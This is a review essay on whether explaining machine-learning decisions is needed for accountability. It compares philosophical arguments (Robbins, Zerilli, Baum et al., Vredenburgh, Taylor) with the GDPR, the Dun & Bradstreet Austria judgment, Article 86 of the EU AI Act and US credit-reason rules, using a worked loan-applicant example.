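Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, argues that methods such as LIME and SHAP can serve an epistemic purpose but never an ethical one. If a method highlights an unexpected feature in photographs of cancerous moles, researchers can test whether that feature is related to cancer. The explanation does not have to match the model perfectly to be useful, because the researchers will check the idea themselves. Similarly, an explanation of a strong chess program's move could help people play better.

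The argument against an ethical use starts by separating outputs that people can check from those they can't. If a model classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it is right, and the patient gains nothing from hearing that the model reacted to a certain pattern at the edge. No similar test can show whether a hiring model chose the best candidate, because even an excellent employee may not have been the best applicant. Robbins puts loan decisions in the same class as hiring decisions. An explanation seems more useful in these cases, because a loan officer who saw that the model had relied on race could reject the result.

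Robbins replies that the model probably will not have race among its inputs. It may instead use a proxy such as an address or a name, or a combination of features that nobody would recognise as a proxy. People can look for the proxies they know about, but they use complex models to find patterns they could not have found themselves. They also have no way to judge whether an explanation describes such a pattern correctly. Robbins compares the explanation method to an outside committee that guesses why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to its members.

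Biopsies may not reveal all of a model's mistakes. Doctors biopsy moles that they suspect are cancerous, so if they rely on the model, a cancer it classifies as harmless may go untested. An explanation showing that the classification depended on the lighting in the photograph would give the doctor a reason to test that mole anyway. Similarly, lenders learn whether their borrowers repay, but not whether the people they refused would have repaid.

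An explanation can have ethical value even though, as the argument about proxies shows, it cannot prove that a model does not discriminate. Suppose an attribution shows that an applicant's postcode took 60 points off her score, in a city where everyone knows that postcodes follow racial lines. She now has new grounds for a complaint, even if the model also contains proxies that nobody has noticed. The comparison with translation also makes simple claims seem harder to check than they are. Anyone with access to the model can test the claim about her postcode, for example. Buijsman makes a similar point about counterfactuals against Durán and Jongsma, who argue that any tool for explaining a model would itself need explaining.

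Buijsman also discusses Robbins's earlier argument that explanation is a Catch-22. To use an explanation, somebody must already know which considerations are acceptable. But anyone who knew that could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. Buijsman replies that people can often recognise good reasons without being able to write down rules. For example, they can tell whether someone drives well but could not fully describe how to drive. Babic and colleagues, who otherwise sympathise with Robbins, add that people may agree on which factors should count without knowing how much each should count. A law school might decide to consider only college grades and an admission test, and use machine learning to find the best way to combine them. If an explanation then revealed a third factor, the school would know that something had gone wrong.

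Robbins recommends avoiding opaque models wherever people need to interpret the result, and Babic and colleagues also favour readable models where they are practical. Their arguments therefore concern explanations added to an opaque model afterwards, and do not settle whether someone who wants accountability would benefit from a readable model.

### Reliable on average

*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between being justified in believing a model's output and being morally justified in acting on it. For belief, the paper applies reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Suppose a novice and an expert birdwatcher both see a bird and correctly believe that it is a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, but the expert's belief is justified because she has a reliable way of identifying birds,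 even though she cannot say exactly how she does it. A model that reliably identifies birds can justify a belief in the same way, so people who want an explanation only so that they can believe the output may not need one.

Decisions that seriously affect people also need a moral justification. Smart and colleagues think this requires that people can contest the decision and hold somebody accountable for it, and that reliability provides neither. A model may correctly predict the rate of re-arrest among 10,000 prisoners but be unable to explain why a particular prisoner is likely to be re-arrested. That prisoner cannot argue with the model or tell it about extenuating circumstances. Smart and colleagues therefore want organisations to surround such models with human procedures, which they call a moral "wrapper", that let people challenge the outputs and hold someone accountable for them.

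This is a good argument for treating the goals as distinct, since a model could fully meet the first standard and fail the second. Smart and colleagues are less convincing when they blame opacity for the failure. Anyone can read the bank's points formula, but an applicant cannot argue with that either, and it has no term for the illness that caused her to miss a payment. A bank with an opaque model can still correct a wrong income and run the model again. An applicant's ability to contest a decision seems to depend mostly on whether someone at the bank will listen to her and has the authority to change the result.

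Smart and colleagues advise developers to keep checking that a model suits the people it serves, because its accuracy can fall when that population changes. Accuracy can also vary within a population. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank's model judges 910 out of 1,000 applicants correctly. It is right about 855 of the 900 with long credit histories in the country, but only 55 of the 100 who have recently immigrated. The overall figure of 91% is true but would mislead a recent immigrant, because the model is right about only 55% of applicants in her group. The bank could give her the 55% figure instead, but the model's accuracy may also differ by age, occupation and savings record. She belongs to many groups, and the bank cannot tell from any group's average whether the model was right about her.

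Buijsman raises a difficulty for the idea that general reliability makes explanation unnecessary. Engineers can use software to flag unusual cases, where models tend to make more mistakes. But the software cannot determine whether the model assessed an unusual loan applicant sensibly or absurdly. Seeing how the model reached its output might help a reviewer who knew enough about lending to tell the difference. Buijsman suspects that whether people catch more mistakes this way is partly an empirical question.

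### Choosing a tool for a purpose

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that people who ask for interpretability usually want it as a means to something else. Pedeferri (2021) summarizes her paper in *Against Interpretability* and reports that she finds the word itself unclear. Someone who wants to understand an algorithm might mean its prediction, its inner workings or the justification for its conclusion. Describing what causes an output does not justify it, any more than a person justifies her conclusion by describing how her neurons are firing. Krishnan recommends starting from the actual aim, such as a fair or trustworthy system, and considering every way of achieving it.

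Krishnan suggests checking for discrimination mainly by looking at a model's results and training data. Buijsman accepts that this will often reveal most problems, but sees no guarantee that it will reveal them all. When a person and a model disagree, Krishnan thinks it helps to know which features each relied on, and that people can find this out by testing the model without following its steps. Buijsman doubts that this is enough. If a loan officer and a model both considered an applicant's income and her missed payment and came to opposite conclusions, a list of the features they used would not show which to believe. When two people disagree in this way, we ask them for their reasons. Buijsman claims only that the case against explanation is incomplete, and says that whether a model needs explaining depends on the stakes and on how well people can detect mistakes without an explanation.

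A means-end account of explanation develops the same idea more systematically. On this account, nobody can say whether a method is suitable until they have specified what it should explain, to whom, and for what further goal. A change to any of these can change which method is suitable. In the loan case, the choices might look like this:

| Who is asking | What they want | A suitable tool |
|---|---|---|
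| An engineer at the bank | To find out why scores fell after an update | Feature attributions and tests on the model |
| The refused applicant | To correct a mistake in her file | A copy of her data and a way to appeal |
| The same applicant, a year later | To qualify for a loan | Advice that allows for what else will change if she acts |
| A regulator | To find out whether the bank turns away good borrowers from one district | An audit of the results |
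| An ombudsman | To find out who approved the cut-off | The bank's records |

The account explains why arguments about the best method often go unresolved, since people have different rows of such a table in mind. It can also show that a method does not suit its stated purpose. LIME was meant to help users trust a model, but a local linear formula will not mean much to a loan officer with no training in mathematics. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* applies a similar test to medicine, treating opacity as a problem to the extent that it might prevent a model from working well for new patients or prevent doctors from making good decisions with its help.

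The means-end account strongly supports the claim that different goals call for different tools, but the goals can still depend on each other. The applicant needs to know what is in her file before she can appeal, so knowledge can be a means to accountability. The same tool can also serve more than one goal. An attribution that helped the engineer find a fault might later help the ombudsman show that the bank knew about it.

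### Explanations no worse than a person's

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) defends the explanations that both Robbins and Babic et al. reject. Critics object that these explanations are incomplete and do not faithfully describe how the model works. Zerilli replies that people can often judge whether a decision was justified without a complete or faithful account. In many cases, a brief explanation that lets them predict what the system will do is enough.

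Suppose a council bans tall buildings. Residents would learn more from the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority, such as protecting the area's recreational facilities, than from scans of the councillors' brains taken in the days before the vote. Zerilli proposes explaining models in a similar way, using an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett observed that the easiest way to predict a chess computer's moves is to treat it as a player who knows the rules and wants to win. Zerilli thinks it can be just as useful to treat a model as if it had beliefs and goals, without claiming that it literally has them.

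For a model that helps to decide on parole, the "beliefs" would be the generalisations it learned from past cases. One might be that someone over 21 who has committed an offence rated above 8 out of 10 for seriousness is a high risk. People who know a few such rules can predict many of the model's scores and criticise them. If the model had learned to associate high criminality with Hispanic heritage and with having a sibling convicted of union picketing, a prisoner would need to know only this to challenge his score. In a real case, LIME showed that a model was using snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies, and people could see that this was a bad reason without a full account of the network.

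Zerilli also argues from parity that models should be held to the same standard of explanation as people, unless there is some special reason to ask for more. Organisations are giving models jobs that people used to do, and we accept brief explanations from people, whose brains are at least as hard to follow as a neural network. Zerilli accepts that people may need a deeper explanation if the brief one does not predict the model's behaviour, if the model relies on a correlation that nobody can make sense of, or if the model malfunctions.

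An explanation can predict a model's scores well and still be wrong about what the model uses. Take the bank whose model used the income flag and ignored the group flag. The brief explanation "The model gives high scores to people with the group flag" correctly predicts 90% of the scores, because the two flags usually go together. Zerilli discusses a similar explanation that cites race, and calls it somewhat misleading but still valuable because it picks up a real connection between race and the scores. That assessment is right for someone who wants to know how different groups fare. But if a campaigner relied on the explanation to accuse the bank of using the group flag, the bank could refute the accusation by deleting that column and showing that the scores stayed the same.

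The argument from parity also leaves out who is accountable for the reason given. A loan officer who gives a brief reason can answer further questions about it, and may lose her job if it turns out to be a lie. When software writes an equally brief reason, no one can be questioned about it or fired over it unless the bank puts a person in charge of what the software writes. Zerilli's standard can help people judge a decision, but it does not by itself give them anyone to hold accountable.

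### Accountability from outside the model

Anyone who accepts that different tools are needed has to say which ones and how well they work. In the loan case, an applicant or a regulator could use at least four tools that do not require explaining how the model works: audits of the results, documentation, appeals and liability.

An outcome audit compares what happens to different people. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital that treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak, then finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as White patients. White patients might be sicker, which would leave the hospital's justification intact. Or the hospital might be failing to recognise illness in Black patients, which could well undermine that justification. To find out which is true, the hospital needs an independent measure of who was ill, but not a description of the model.

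An auditor of the bank needs to know whether the people it refused would have repaid. One way to find out is to lend to some of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bank agrees to lend to 400 people chosen at random from those who score slightly below its cut-off of 600, half from the north of the city and half from the south. Of the 200 northerners, 32 (16%) fail to repay, compared with 12 (6%) of the 200 southerners and 12% of borrowers who score just above the cut-off. The bank has been turning away southerners who are safer than some of the people it accepts. The auditor can show this without seeing the formula, and the bank cannot rebut it by pointing out that the model never reads anyone's address.

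The auditor found the problem because she thought to compare north with south. If the model had been unfair to self-employed people who had recently moved house, this comparison might have shown nothing. She could not have checked every group, since 20 yes-or-no characteristics divide applicants into more than a million. Most of these groups would be empty or tiny, and some of the rest would appear badly treated just by chance. Robbins objects that people can search explanations only for the proxies they know about, and the same difficulty applies to audits. A readable model, by contrast, can reveal a problem that nobody was looking for, as it did with the pneumonia patients who had asthma. An auditor can also get ideas from complaints, since self-employed people may notice that the bank keeps refusing them.

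Documentation records which data the bank used, what tests it ran, who set the cut-off and when anyone changed it. Babic and colleagues show why dates matter with the example of a hospital that treats the sickest patients first, sees that this produces a racial imbalance, and switches to treating the poorest first. The total for the whole period may look balanced, although the hospital applied different rules to patients who came at different times. An audit of the totals would miss the switch, but an ombudsman could see it in a dated record and would know whom to question. Records are much less informative about what a model has learned. A bank can truthfully write that it removed race from the data while its model relies on postcodes.

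Appeals deal with individual complaints, which can't be settled by looking at averages. Our applicant scored 540. If she shows the bank a contract for a new job at £48,000, her score rises to 612 and she gets the loan. If she shows instead that the missed payment was somebody else's, it rises only to 570, and the refusal stands. A reviewer could make the same corrections with an opaque model by changing the inputs and running it again. If the applicant missed the payment because she was in hospital, a reviewer would need the authority to overrule the model. Babic and colleagues suggest that organisations could justify many decisions only to people who apply for a justification, but that people may have a right to one when the decision is very sensitive, such as who receives scarce medical care. They think that having to give reasons limits an organisation's power, because other people can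 dispute those reasons, and that it shows respect for the person who loses out. They also recognise that an organisation might use justifications only to placate people.

An appeal helps only an applicant who suspects that the bank has made a mistake, and she must at least know what information it holds about her. Winning an appeal also doesn't help other people in the same position. Each of the southerners in the audit could appeal and be told that the bank had their details right and had applied the cut-off correctly. They need the auditor's figures to show that the cut-off was wrong for them. The applicant with the new job still needs an appeal, because the auditor's figures don't cover her contract.

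A liability law could require the bank to compensate the southerners it refused once an audit had revealed the pattern, whether or not anyone could find the cause in the model. The bank would then have a reason to look for the cause itself, and it is better placed to do so than the applicants. Compensation would still be approximate, since about 6% of those southerners would not have repaid and no one could tell from the audit which ones. Babic and colleagues hold the people behind an unjustified decision blameworthy, and Smart and colleagues say that only humans meet the criteria for moral responsibility, so neither group would let the bank blame the model.

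Together these tools could satisfy much of Bovens's definition of accountability. The bank still has to explain its conduct to an ombudsman or a court, but it can do so by saying what it tested, what it found and why it kept using the model.

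## The view that accountability depends on knowledge of the model

A bank can defend its lending to an ombudsman without describing its model, but it still has to provide some true information. If it made up the applicant's score or its test results, the ombudsman would be judging a decision the bank never made. Some writers therefore take an intermediate view, accepting that understanding a decision and holding someone accountable for it are different goals, but arguing that the second requires some true information about how the decision was made. Few people would deny this general claim, but they disagree about who needs the information and how much of it has to concern the model.

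In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2017), who are computer scientists and lawyers, defend a modest version of this view. They define an explanation as a description, in terms people can follow, of how a decision-maker got from certain inputs to a conclusion. For legal purposes, it should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a particular factor would have changed the result, and why two similar cases came out differently. Answering these doesn't require the model's weights, since a bank, for example, can rerun an application with one detail changed.

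They also do not think that every decision needs an explanation. In their account, the law usually demands one from people only if the decision affected somebody else, there is some reason to suspect a mistake, and finding the mistake would do some good, for instance because the victim could claim compensation. They describe two other routes to accountability, mathematical guarantees about a system and statistical evidence of how it performs. Both provide knowledge about the model without explaining a particular output.

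### Herbert and April

A more demanding argument concerns the person who has to answer for a decision. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that such a person often needs an explanation before she decides. By accountability they mean moral responsibility, in the sense that it would be fitting to blame her if she did wrong. Their argument has roughly these premises:

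1. When a decision wrongs someone, it should be possible to hold a person responsible for it.
2. For many decisions that people make with the help of AI, the only suitable candidate is a "human in the loop", who sees the system's recommendation and makes the final choice.
3. A person is responsible for an action only if she is in a position to know what she is doing, including what makes it wrong.
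4. Without an explanation of the recommendation, the human in the loop is often not in that position.

One example used to illustrate the argument involves Herbert, a human resources manager, and April, a Black woman who applies for a job at his company. If a biased system rejects April and nobody is to blame, she is in the same moral position as the victim of a natural disaster. This seems wrong, because many people helped to build and install the system. People who expect to be blamed also have a reason to be careful.

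The argument needs the second premise because one might prefer to blame the developers or whoever bought the system. Baum and colleagues reply that with so many people involved, it can be hard to find anyone at fault. Even a well-tested system can go wrong when unusual features combine in a way that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. The developers may also have built the least biased system possible, in which case they have done nothing wrong even if it treats a few people unfairly.

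The third premise is the epistemic condition on moral responsibility, which many philosophers accept in some form. If someone turns on a light and, through a fault she could not have foreseen, electrocutes her neighbour, she is responsible for turning on the light but not for electrocuting him. Similarly, suppose Herbert rejects April because the system advised it. The system is biased against Black women, but an accreditation body has approved it and he reasonably believes it is fair. He knows he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her, so he is not responsible for the discrimination.

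An explanation could change this even if it never mentioned race. If Herbert learned that the system had relied on April's university, hobbies and postcode, he might notice that the university was historically Black and check how the system rated similar candidates. Baum and colleagues accept that this would not always work, because Herbert would need to know that such systems can discriminate through proxies.

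In their second case, Herbert disagrees with the system. He has read the applications himself and put April in his top three because of her grades, her work abroad and a useful foreign language, but the system leaves her out of its top three. Its ranking may reflect bias, or it may reflect a real tendency for people with this combination of strengths to leave soon for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so Baum and colleagues conclude that whatever he decides will be arbitrary. They add that a recommendation can improve his decisions only when it differs from his own view, which is when he needs the explanation.

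"Arbitrary" seems too strong. Herbert could interview April again or ask a colleague to read her application. He could also go by past performance, as Baum and colleagues concede in a note. Suppose he is right about 70% of candidates, the system is right about 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 candidates, they would disagree about 38, and the system would be right about 24 of those. Following it would be a reasonable policy, but Herbert would not know whether April was one of the other 14, or whether the error was due to her race. An explanation could also help him if the system had found a real pattern, because he could ask April about her plans instead of rejecting her for what other people did.

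The third premise may seem to reward companies for keeping their staff ignorant. Baum and colleagues can largely avoid this result, because they allow that a person is indirectly responsible for a wrong if her ignorance was her own fault. A company that had read about biased hiring software and still bought a system nobody could question would struggle to claim that its ignorance was blameless. But this reply weakens the second premise, because somebody other than Herbert will more often be to blame.

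The argument requires little knowledge of the model. Baum and colleagues want explanations that give reasons, as a human adviser would. In their view, these explanations need to mention only the most relevant considerations, but the system must have actually relied on them. Herbert could also suspect discrimination if a test showed that the system ranked Black women below equally qualified candidates, although Baum and colleagues point out that companies often lack the data for such tests and that a bias may not show up in overall figures.

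The argument also does not cover every kind of accountability. Under Bovens's definition, April's employer could answer to a tribunal, lose and pay her compensation even if no individual knew that the system was biased. Baum and colleagues leave this possibility open and mention strict liability, under which the keeper of a car pays for the damage it causes whether or not anyone was at fault. So they give a good reason to think that blaming the person who made the decision depends on what that person could know, but making a company pay does not depend on this in the same way.

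### Advocating for oneself

In *The Right to Explanation* (2021), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have an important interest in informed self-advocacy, her term for being able to represent their own interests to those who make decisions about them. People cannot easily avoid dealing with banks, employers and government offices. To pursue their aims within these institutions, they need to know the rules and how the rules apply to them. They also need this knowledge after a decision, so that they can object if someone has applied a rule wrongly or if the rule itself is unfair. Vredenburgh holds that this interest is important enough to justify the burden of providing explanations, and that people therefore have a right to them.

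One kind of explanation describes how the rules led to the decision, and another justifies the rules. The refused applicant needs the first kind to discover that the bank counted a missed payment that was not hers, and the second to argue that payments missed during a hospital stay should not count. Knowledge of the model cannot supply the second kind, which has to come from the people who chose what the model would predict and how the bank would use the score.

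The first kind does depend on the model, but how much an applicant needs to know varies with what she wants to do. To correct her file, she needs to know what is in it and which entries count against her, while to plan for next year, she needs to know what change would be enough. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, observes that information can support someone's autonomy even when she cannot change the result. If an insurer refuses someone because of an existing illness, she can look for another insurer or vote for a different health system, and someone who learns that she lost a lottery can stop wondering what she did wrong.

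It is less clear that the applicant herself needs the knowledge. An advice centre could examine the decision and complain on her behalf, as a lawyer does for a client who does not understand the law. This would protect her interest in getting the right result, perhaps better than if she complained herself, since many people lack the time to argue with a bank. It would do less for her interest in speaking for herself and planning her own life. Even with an adviser, she needs enough information to suspect that something is wrong and to decide what she wants the adviser to ask for.

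### Power that the public has authorised

A third argument concerns what citizens need to know. According to Taylor, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that automated decisions intensify existing relations of political power, and that such power must meet a publicity requirement, meaning that the people who authorise its use must be able to tell whether those who hold it are using it legitimately and with proper authority. Lazar thinks they cannot do this unless the decisions are explainable.

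The argument applies most directly to public bodies. Suppose a parliament tells a health service to give extra care to the patients who need it most, and the service buys a model that, like the American hospitals' algorithm, uses the cost of care as a measure of need. Voters and their representatives must know how the model measures need to tell whether the service is obeying the law, but they do not need to know why it gave one patient a score of 62. A document that stated the model's target and compared its rankings with patients' illnesses would be more useful to them than even a large number of explanations of individual scores.

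In 2020, British ministers cancelled exams because of the pandemic, and officials calculated grades with a formula that took each school's expected performance into account. Taylor notes that pupils at underperforming schools got lower grades and that there was a public outcry. The government abandoned the calculated grades within days. Most of the protesters could not have reproduced the calculation, but they knew the important fact that a pupil's grade depended partly on her school.

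Public knowledge of this kind can therefore be shallow, but it must be true and concern the right feature. When officials write a formula themselves, someone can say in advance which features are controversial. But if an opaque model learned its own rules, even the officials may not know that it relies on something Parliament would have forbidden. The democratic argument then gives them a reason to test the model or use a readable one.

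### The case against a right to explanation

Taylor accepts that access to explanations would be good for transparency, fairness and autonomy, and would help people judge whether a system harms society. But she points out that people have a right to explanations only if it is also reasonable to impose the burden of providing them, and she gives three reasons to doubt that it is.

Her first reason is that the explanations may not be available. She assumes that one can at least partly explain an event by identifying a factor without which it would not have happened. This is easy with a simple decision tree, but she considers it an open question whether anyone can reliably find such factors in a very complex system.

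Her second reason is that the goals often require something deeper than a list of such factors. If a bank refuses someone a mortgage because she lacks a long credit history, it matters why the bank looks at that history. A long history may be good evidence that a person uses credit responsibly, or it may only correlate with wealth. The second basis is arguably less fair and could entrench inequality. To distinguish them, the applicant has to ask for a reason, and Taylor doubts that it even makes sense to ask an automated system for one, which she compares to asking a cloud why it rained on her.

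Her third reason is that a right to such explanations would subject banks, schools, hospitals and police forces to far more scrutiny than actuaries and bank managers ever faced. This means the case for the right has to be very strong, though she does not think it settles the matter.

Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich or supports racist sentencing, that is enough to object to it, however it works internally. She compares this to the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what misogynists think.

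The first reason is strongest for systems with enormous inputs, such as YouTube's video recommender. A credit model that uses thirty facts about a person is easier to test, because the bank can change one or two facts at a time and record how the score changes. This would not reveal everything about the model, but it would identify some of the factors that affected the score.

The second reason is a good objection to asking a model for its motives, but the applicant can ask the bank instead. Somebody there decided to use a long history of borrowing, or to let the model use it, and she can ask that person to defend the choice. Taylor replies that companies usually keep their reasons secret too. That is true, but a law can require a company to disclose its reasons, while it can't make a neural network easy to follow. If the bank's best reason is that the feature improved its predictions, that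 answer is useful for her complaint.

The size of the burden depends on what the right entitles people to. A full account of how an institution makes its decisions would take a lot of work. A short, true statement of the main reasons takes much less, and American lenders have had to provide one since the 1970s, whether a person or a computer made the decision.

Taylor's alternative is also incomplete. She acknowledges that a fuller proposal would have to show how information about outcomes can protect individual autonomy. Our applicant would not learn from an audit showing that the bank treats every group fairly that somebody else's missed payment is on her file.

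### Dun & Bradstreet and the ten-euro phone contract

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes without human involvement, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In both cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions.

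Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears in recital 71 of the GDPR, which helps to interpret the rules, but not in either article. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025.

The case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked how it had reached this result, Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Yet the score it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her more, and it went to court, claiming that the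 rest was a trade secret.

An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law. The company provided nothing further, so CK had to ask another court, in Vienna, to enforce the ruling. That court asked an expert what she ought to receive. The expert's list included the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data got the same value. To let her check all this, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

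The Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated procedure worked and of its result in their case. The organisation must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The complexity of the system does not excuse the organisation from explaining it. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

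For our applicant, such an explanation might say that an income of £45,000 would have got her the loan. The points formula is simple enough for many people to use, so it is unclear whether the Court would have objected if the bank had sent her that instead. The Court would have objected to a printout of a neural network's weights, because it would be useless to her even though it contains more information about the model than the sentence about her income.

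The Court also stated that, in the case of automated decisions, the main purpose of the information is to let people use their rights under Article 22 to express their views and contest the decision. They could not fully do so without understanding the reasons for it. The subtitle of the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

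The judgment therefore requires the explanation to be both factual and useful. The words "actually applied" rule out a merely plausible account of how the scoring might have worked. The Court specifically said that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference between the good score it had sent CK and the assessment that led to the refusal. But the company only has to disclose facts about its model that CK can understand and use.

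The applicant does not have to receive all the knowledge herself. If an organisation believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. A judge may therefore examine the formula while the applicant gets a short account of it. This arrangement fits the intermediate view, provided the applicant can trust the judge to check that the account matches the formula.

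The Court interpreted the GDPR but did not decide CK's dispute, which went back to the court in Vienna. It also did not say whether the phone company should have given her a contract.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a further right to an explanation, which covers some decisions in which people take part. Article 86 (current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*) applies when an organisation makes a decision about a person based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act. The list includes systems for credit scoring and recruitment, but the right does not cover those for critical infrastructure such as water and electricity. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She is then entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role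 in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

This would help April. If Herbert really makes up his own mind after reading the system's advice, the decision is not solely automated, so Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover it. Article 86 has no such requirement, so his company would have to tell her that a system had ranked her, how Herbert used the ranking, and what the decision mainly rested on.

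Article 86 does not specify how much the company must explain about the system's internal workings. "The system ranked you tenth and we interviewed the top three" describes the system's role and might count as the main element of the decision. But April would want to know why she came tenth, and if the ranking decided the outcome, it is hard to see how an explanation could be meaningful without that reason. Article 86 requires facts about how the company used the system and, on a wider reading, facts about the model as well.

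Article 86 does not provide a way to challenge the decision, although a separate article lets people complain to the authorities about breaches of the Act. Those who advise on it still treat the explanation as a step towards a challenge. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, describes the explanation as a foundation for exercising one's rights. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from a federation of consumer groups that campaigned for the article, says that the explanation must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), a guide for companies on the Austrian social ministry's website, says that an explanation is "often" a prerequisite for claiming compensation or taking legal action. Someone can sometimes prove her case without one, from a pattern of results.

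In December 2026 the right is formally in force but probably has little effect. The companion guide for consumers, the Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), said it would apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then postponed parts of the Act, but it left Article 86 and the general starting date unchanged. The sections that classify systems as high-risk and set out the duties of those who make and use them will not apply to the listed systems until 2 December 2027. Since Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, it is doubtful that anyone can rely on it before then.

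Even after that date, some people may have to wait, because the amended Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. Read literally, these rules mean a bank could keep using an old credit model without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. AlgoSoc argues that its practical impact may therefore be limited by overlap with the GDPR.

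### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, by contrast, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives rejected credit applicants the right to a statement of the specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a letter may simply list "length of residence".

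The duty to give credit applicants reasons includes a limited but strict requirement to know facts about the model. A lender that does not know which factors lowered an applicant's score cannot be sure that the reasons it gives are true. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, said in 2022 that lenders may not escape the duty by using a model too complex for them to identify the reasons. That statement was guidance, but the duty itself comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B.

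The commentary leaves lenders free to choose how they select the reasons, and describes two acceptable methods. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. Suppose the average applicant who only just passes our bank's test has an income of £38,000, five years of credit history and 0.4 missed payments, which gives a score of exactly 600. The refused applicant, who scored 540, would compare as follows:

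| Factor | Points below the average of all applicants | Points below the average of those who only just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 32 |
| Credit history | 20 | 10 |
| Missed payment | 15 | 18 |

As before, the choice of baseline determines which reasons a two-reason letter gives. Under one method the letter cites her income and credit history, and under the other it cites her income and missed payment. If the missed payment was somebody else's, only the second letter would prompt her to check her file. The bank could avoid this problem here by listing all three factors, but a real model may have dozens, and the commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful.

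The notice does not give the applicant a right to a new decision, so she has to find another way to challenge the one she got. If the bank used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to tell her which agency supplied the report and that she can get a free copy and dispute any errors. If she suspects discrimination, she can sue. False reasons in the notice could help her case, but even true reasons might not reveal that the bank's model relied on a proxy for her race.

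### What these laws have joined

The European and American rules combine knowledge and accountability in different proportions.

| Rule | Facts about the model | Reasons for the decision | Means of challenge | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | How the system actually used the person's data | Enough for her to understand the result | None of its own, but mainly serves Article 22 | In force |
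| GDPR, Article 22(3) | None | None in the article itself | Human intervention, a hearing and a right to contest | In force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role, and perhaps more | The main elements of the decision | None of its own | Formally applies, but probably has little effect until December 2027 |
| US credit rules | Which factors the lender actually scored | The principal reasons | Disputes over credit reports, and lawsuits, under separate provisions | In force |

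None of these rules requires an organisation to give the person a complete account of its model. All three rules about information require some true facts, which are supposed to help her do something. That fits the intermediate view better than the view that the two goals are the same. The Court of Justice treats understanding as a means to a further aim when it says that people need to understand a decision in order to contest it.

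But lawmakers could have kept the goals of knowledge and accountability separate. The US Congress banned lending discrimination on grounds of sex and marital status in 1974, and added the duty to give reasons only in 1976. The Senate committee that recommended this duty expected it to discourage discrimination, show refused applicants where their credit was weak, and give them a chance to correct mistakes. These are good reasons to put both goals in one law, but a lender was already answerable for discrimination before it had to explain its decisions. A victim still needed evidence, which might have come from the lender's records or its treatment of other customers.

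Dun & Bradstreet's case also shows that a court can hold a company to account while knowing very little about its model. The Austrian court that ruled against it in 2019 did not need the formula, because the company's fault was failing to explain itself. Lawmakers could extend this approach by requiring lenders to reconsider any refusal they cannot explain, or to pay compensation. Such a rule would put pressure on companies that use opaque models to avoid scrutiny, but CK would still not know whether she had been a bad risk for €10 a month.

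## Whether a good explanation can be defined without saying what it is for

A court that orders a company to explain a credit score needs a way to judge whether the explanation is good. If the epistemic goal has its own standard, a computer scientist could apply it for the court without knowing whether the explanation was for an engineer, a regulator or the person refused credit. Otherwise, she would first have to ask what the explanation was for.

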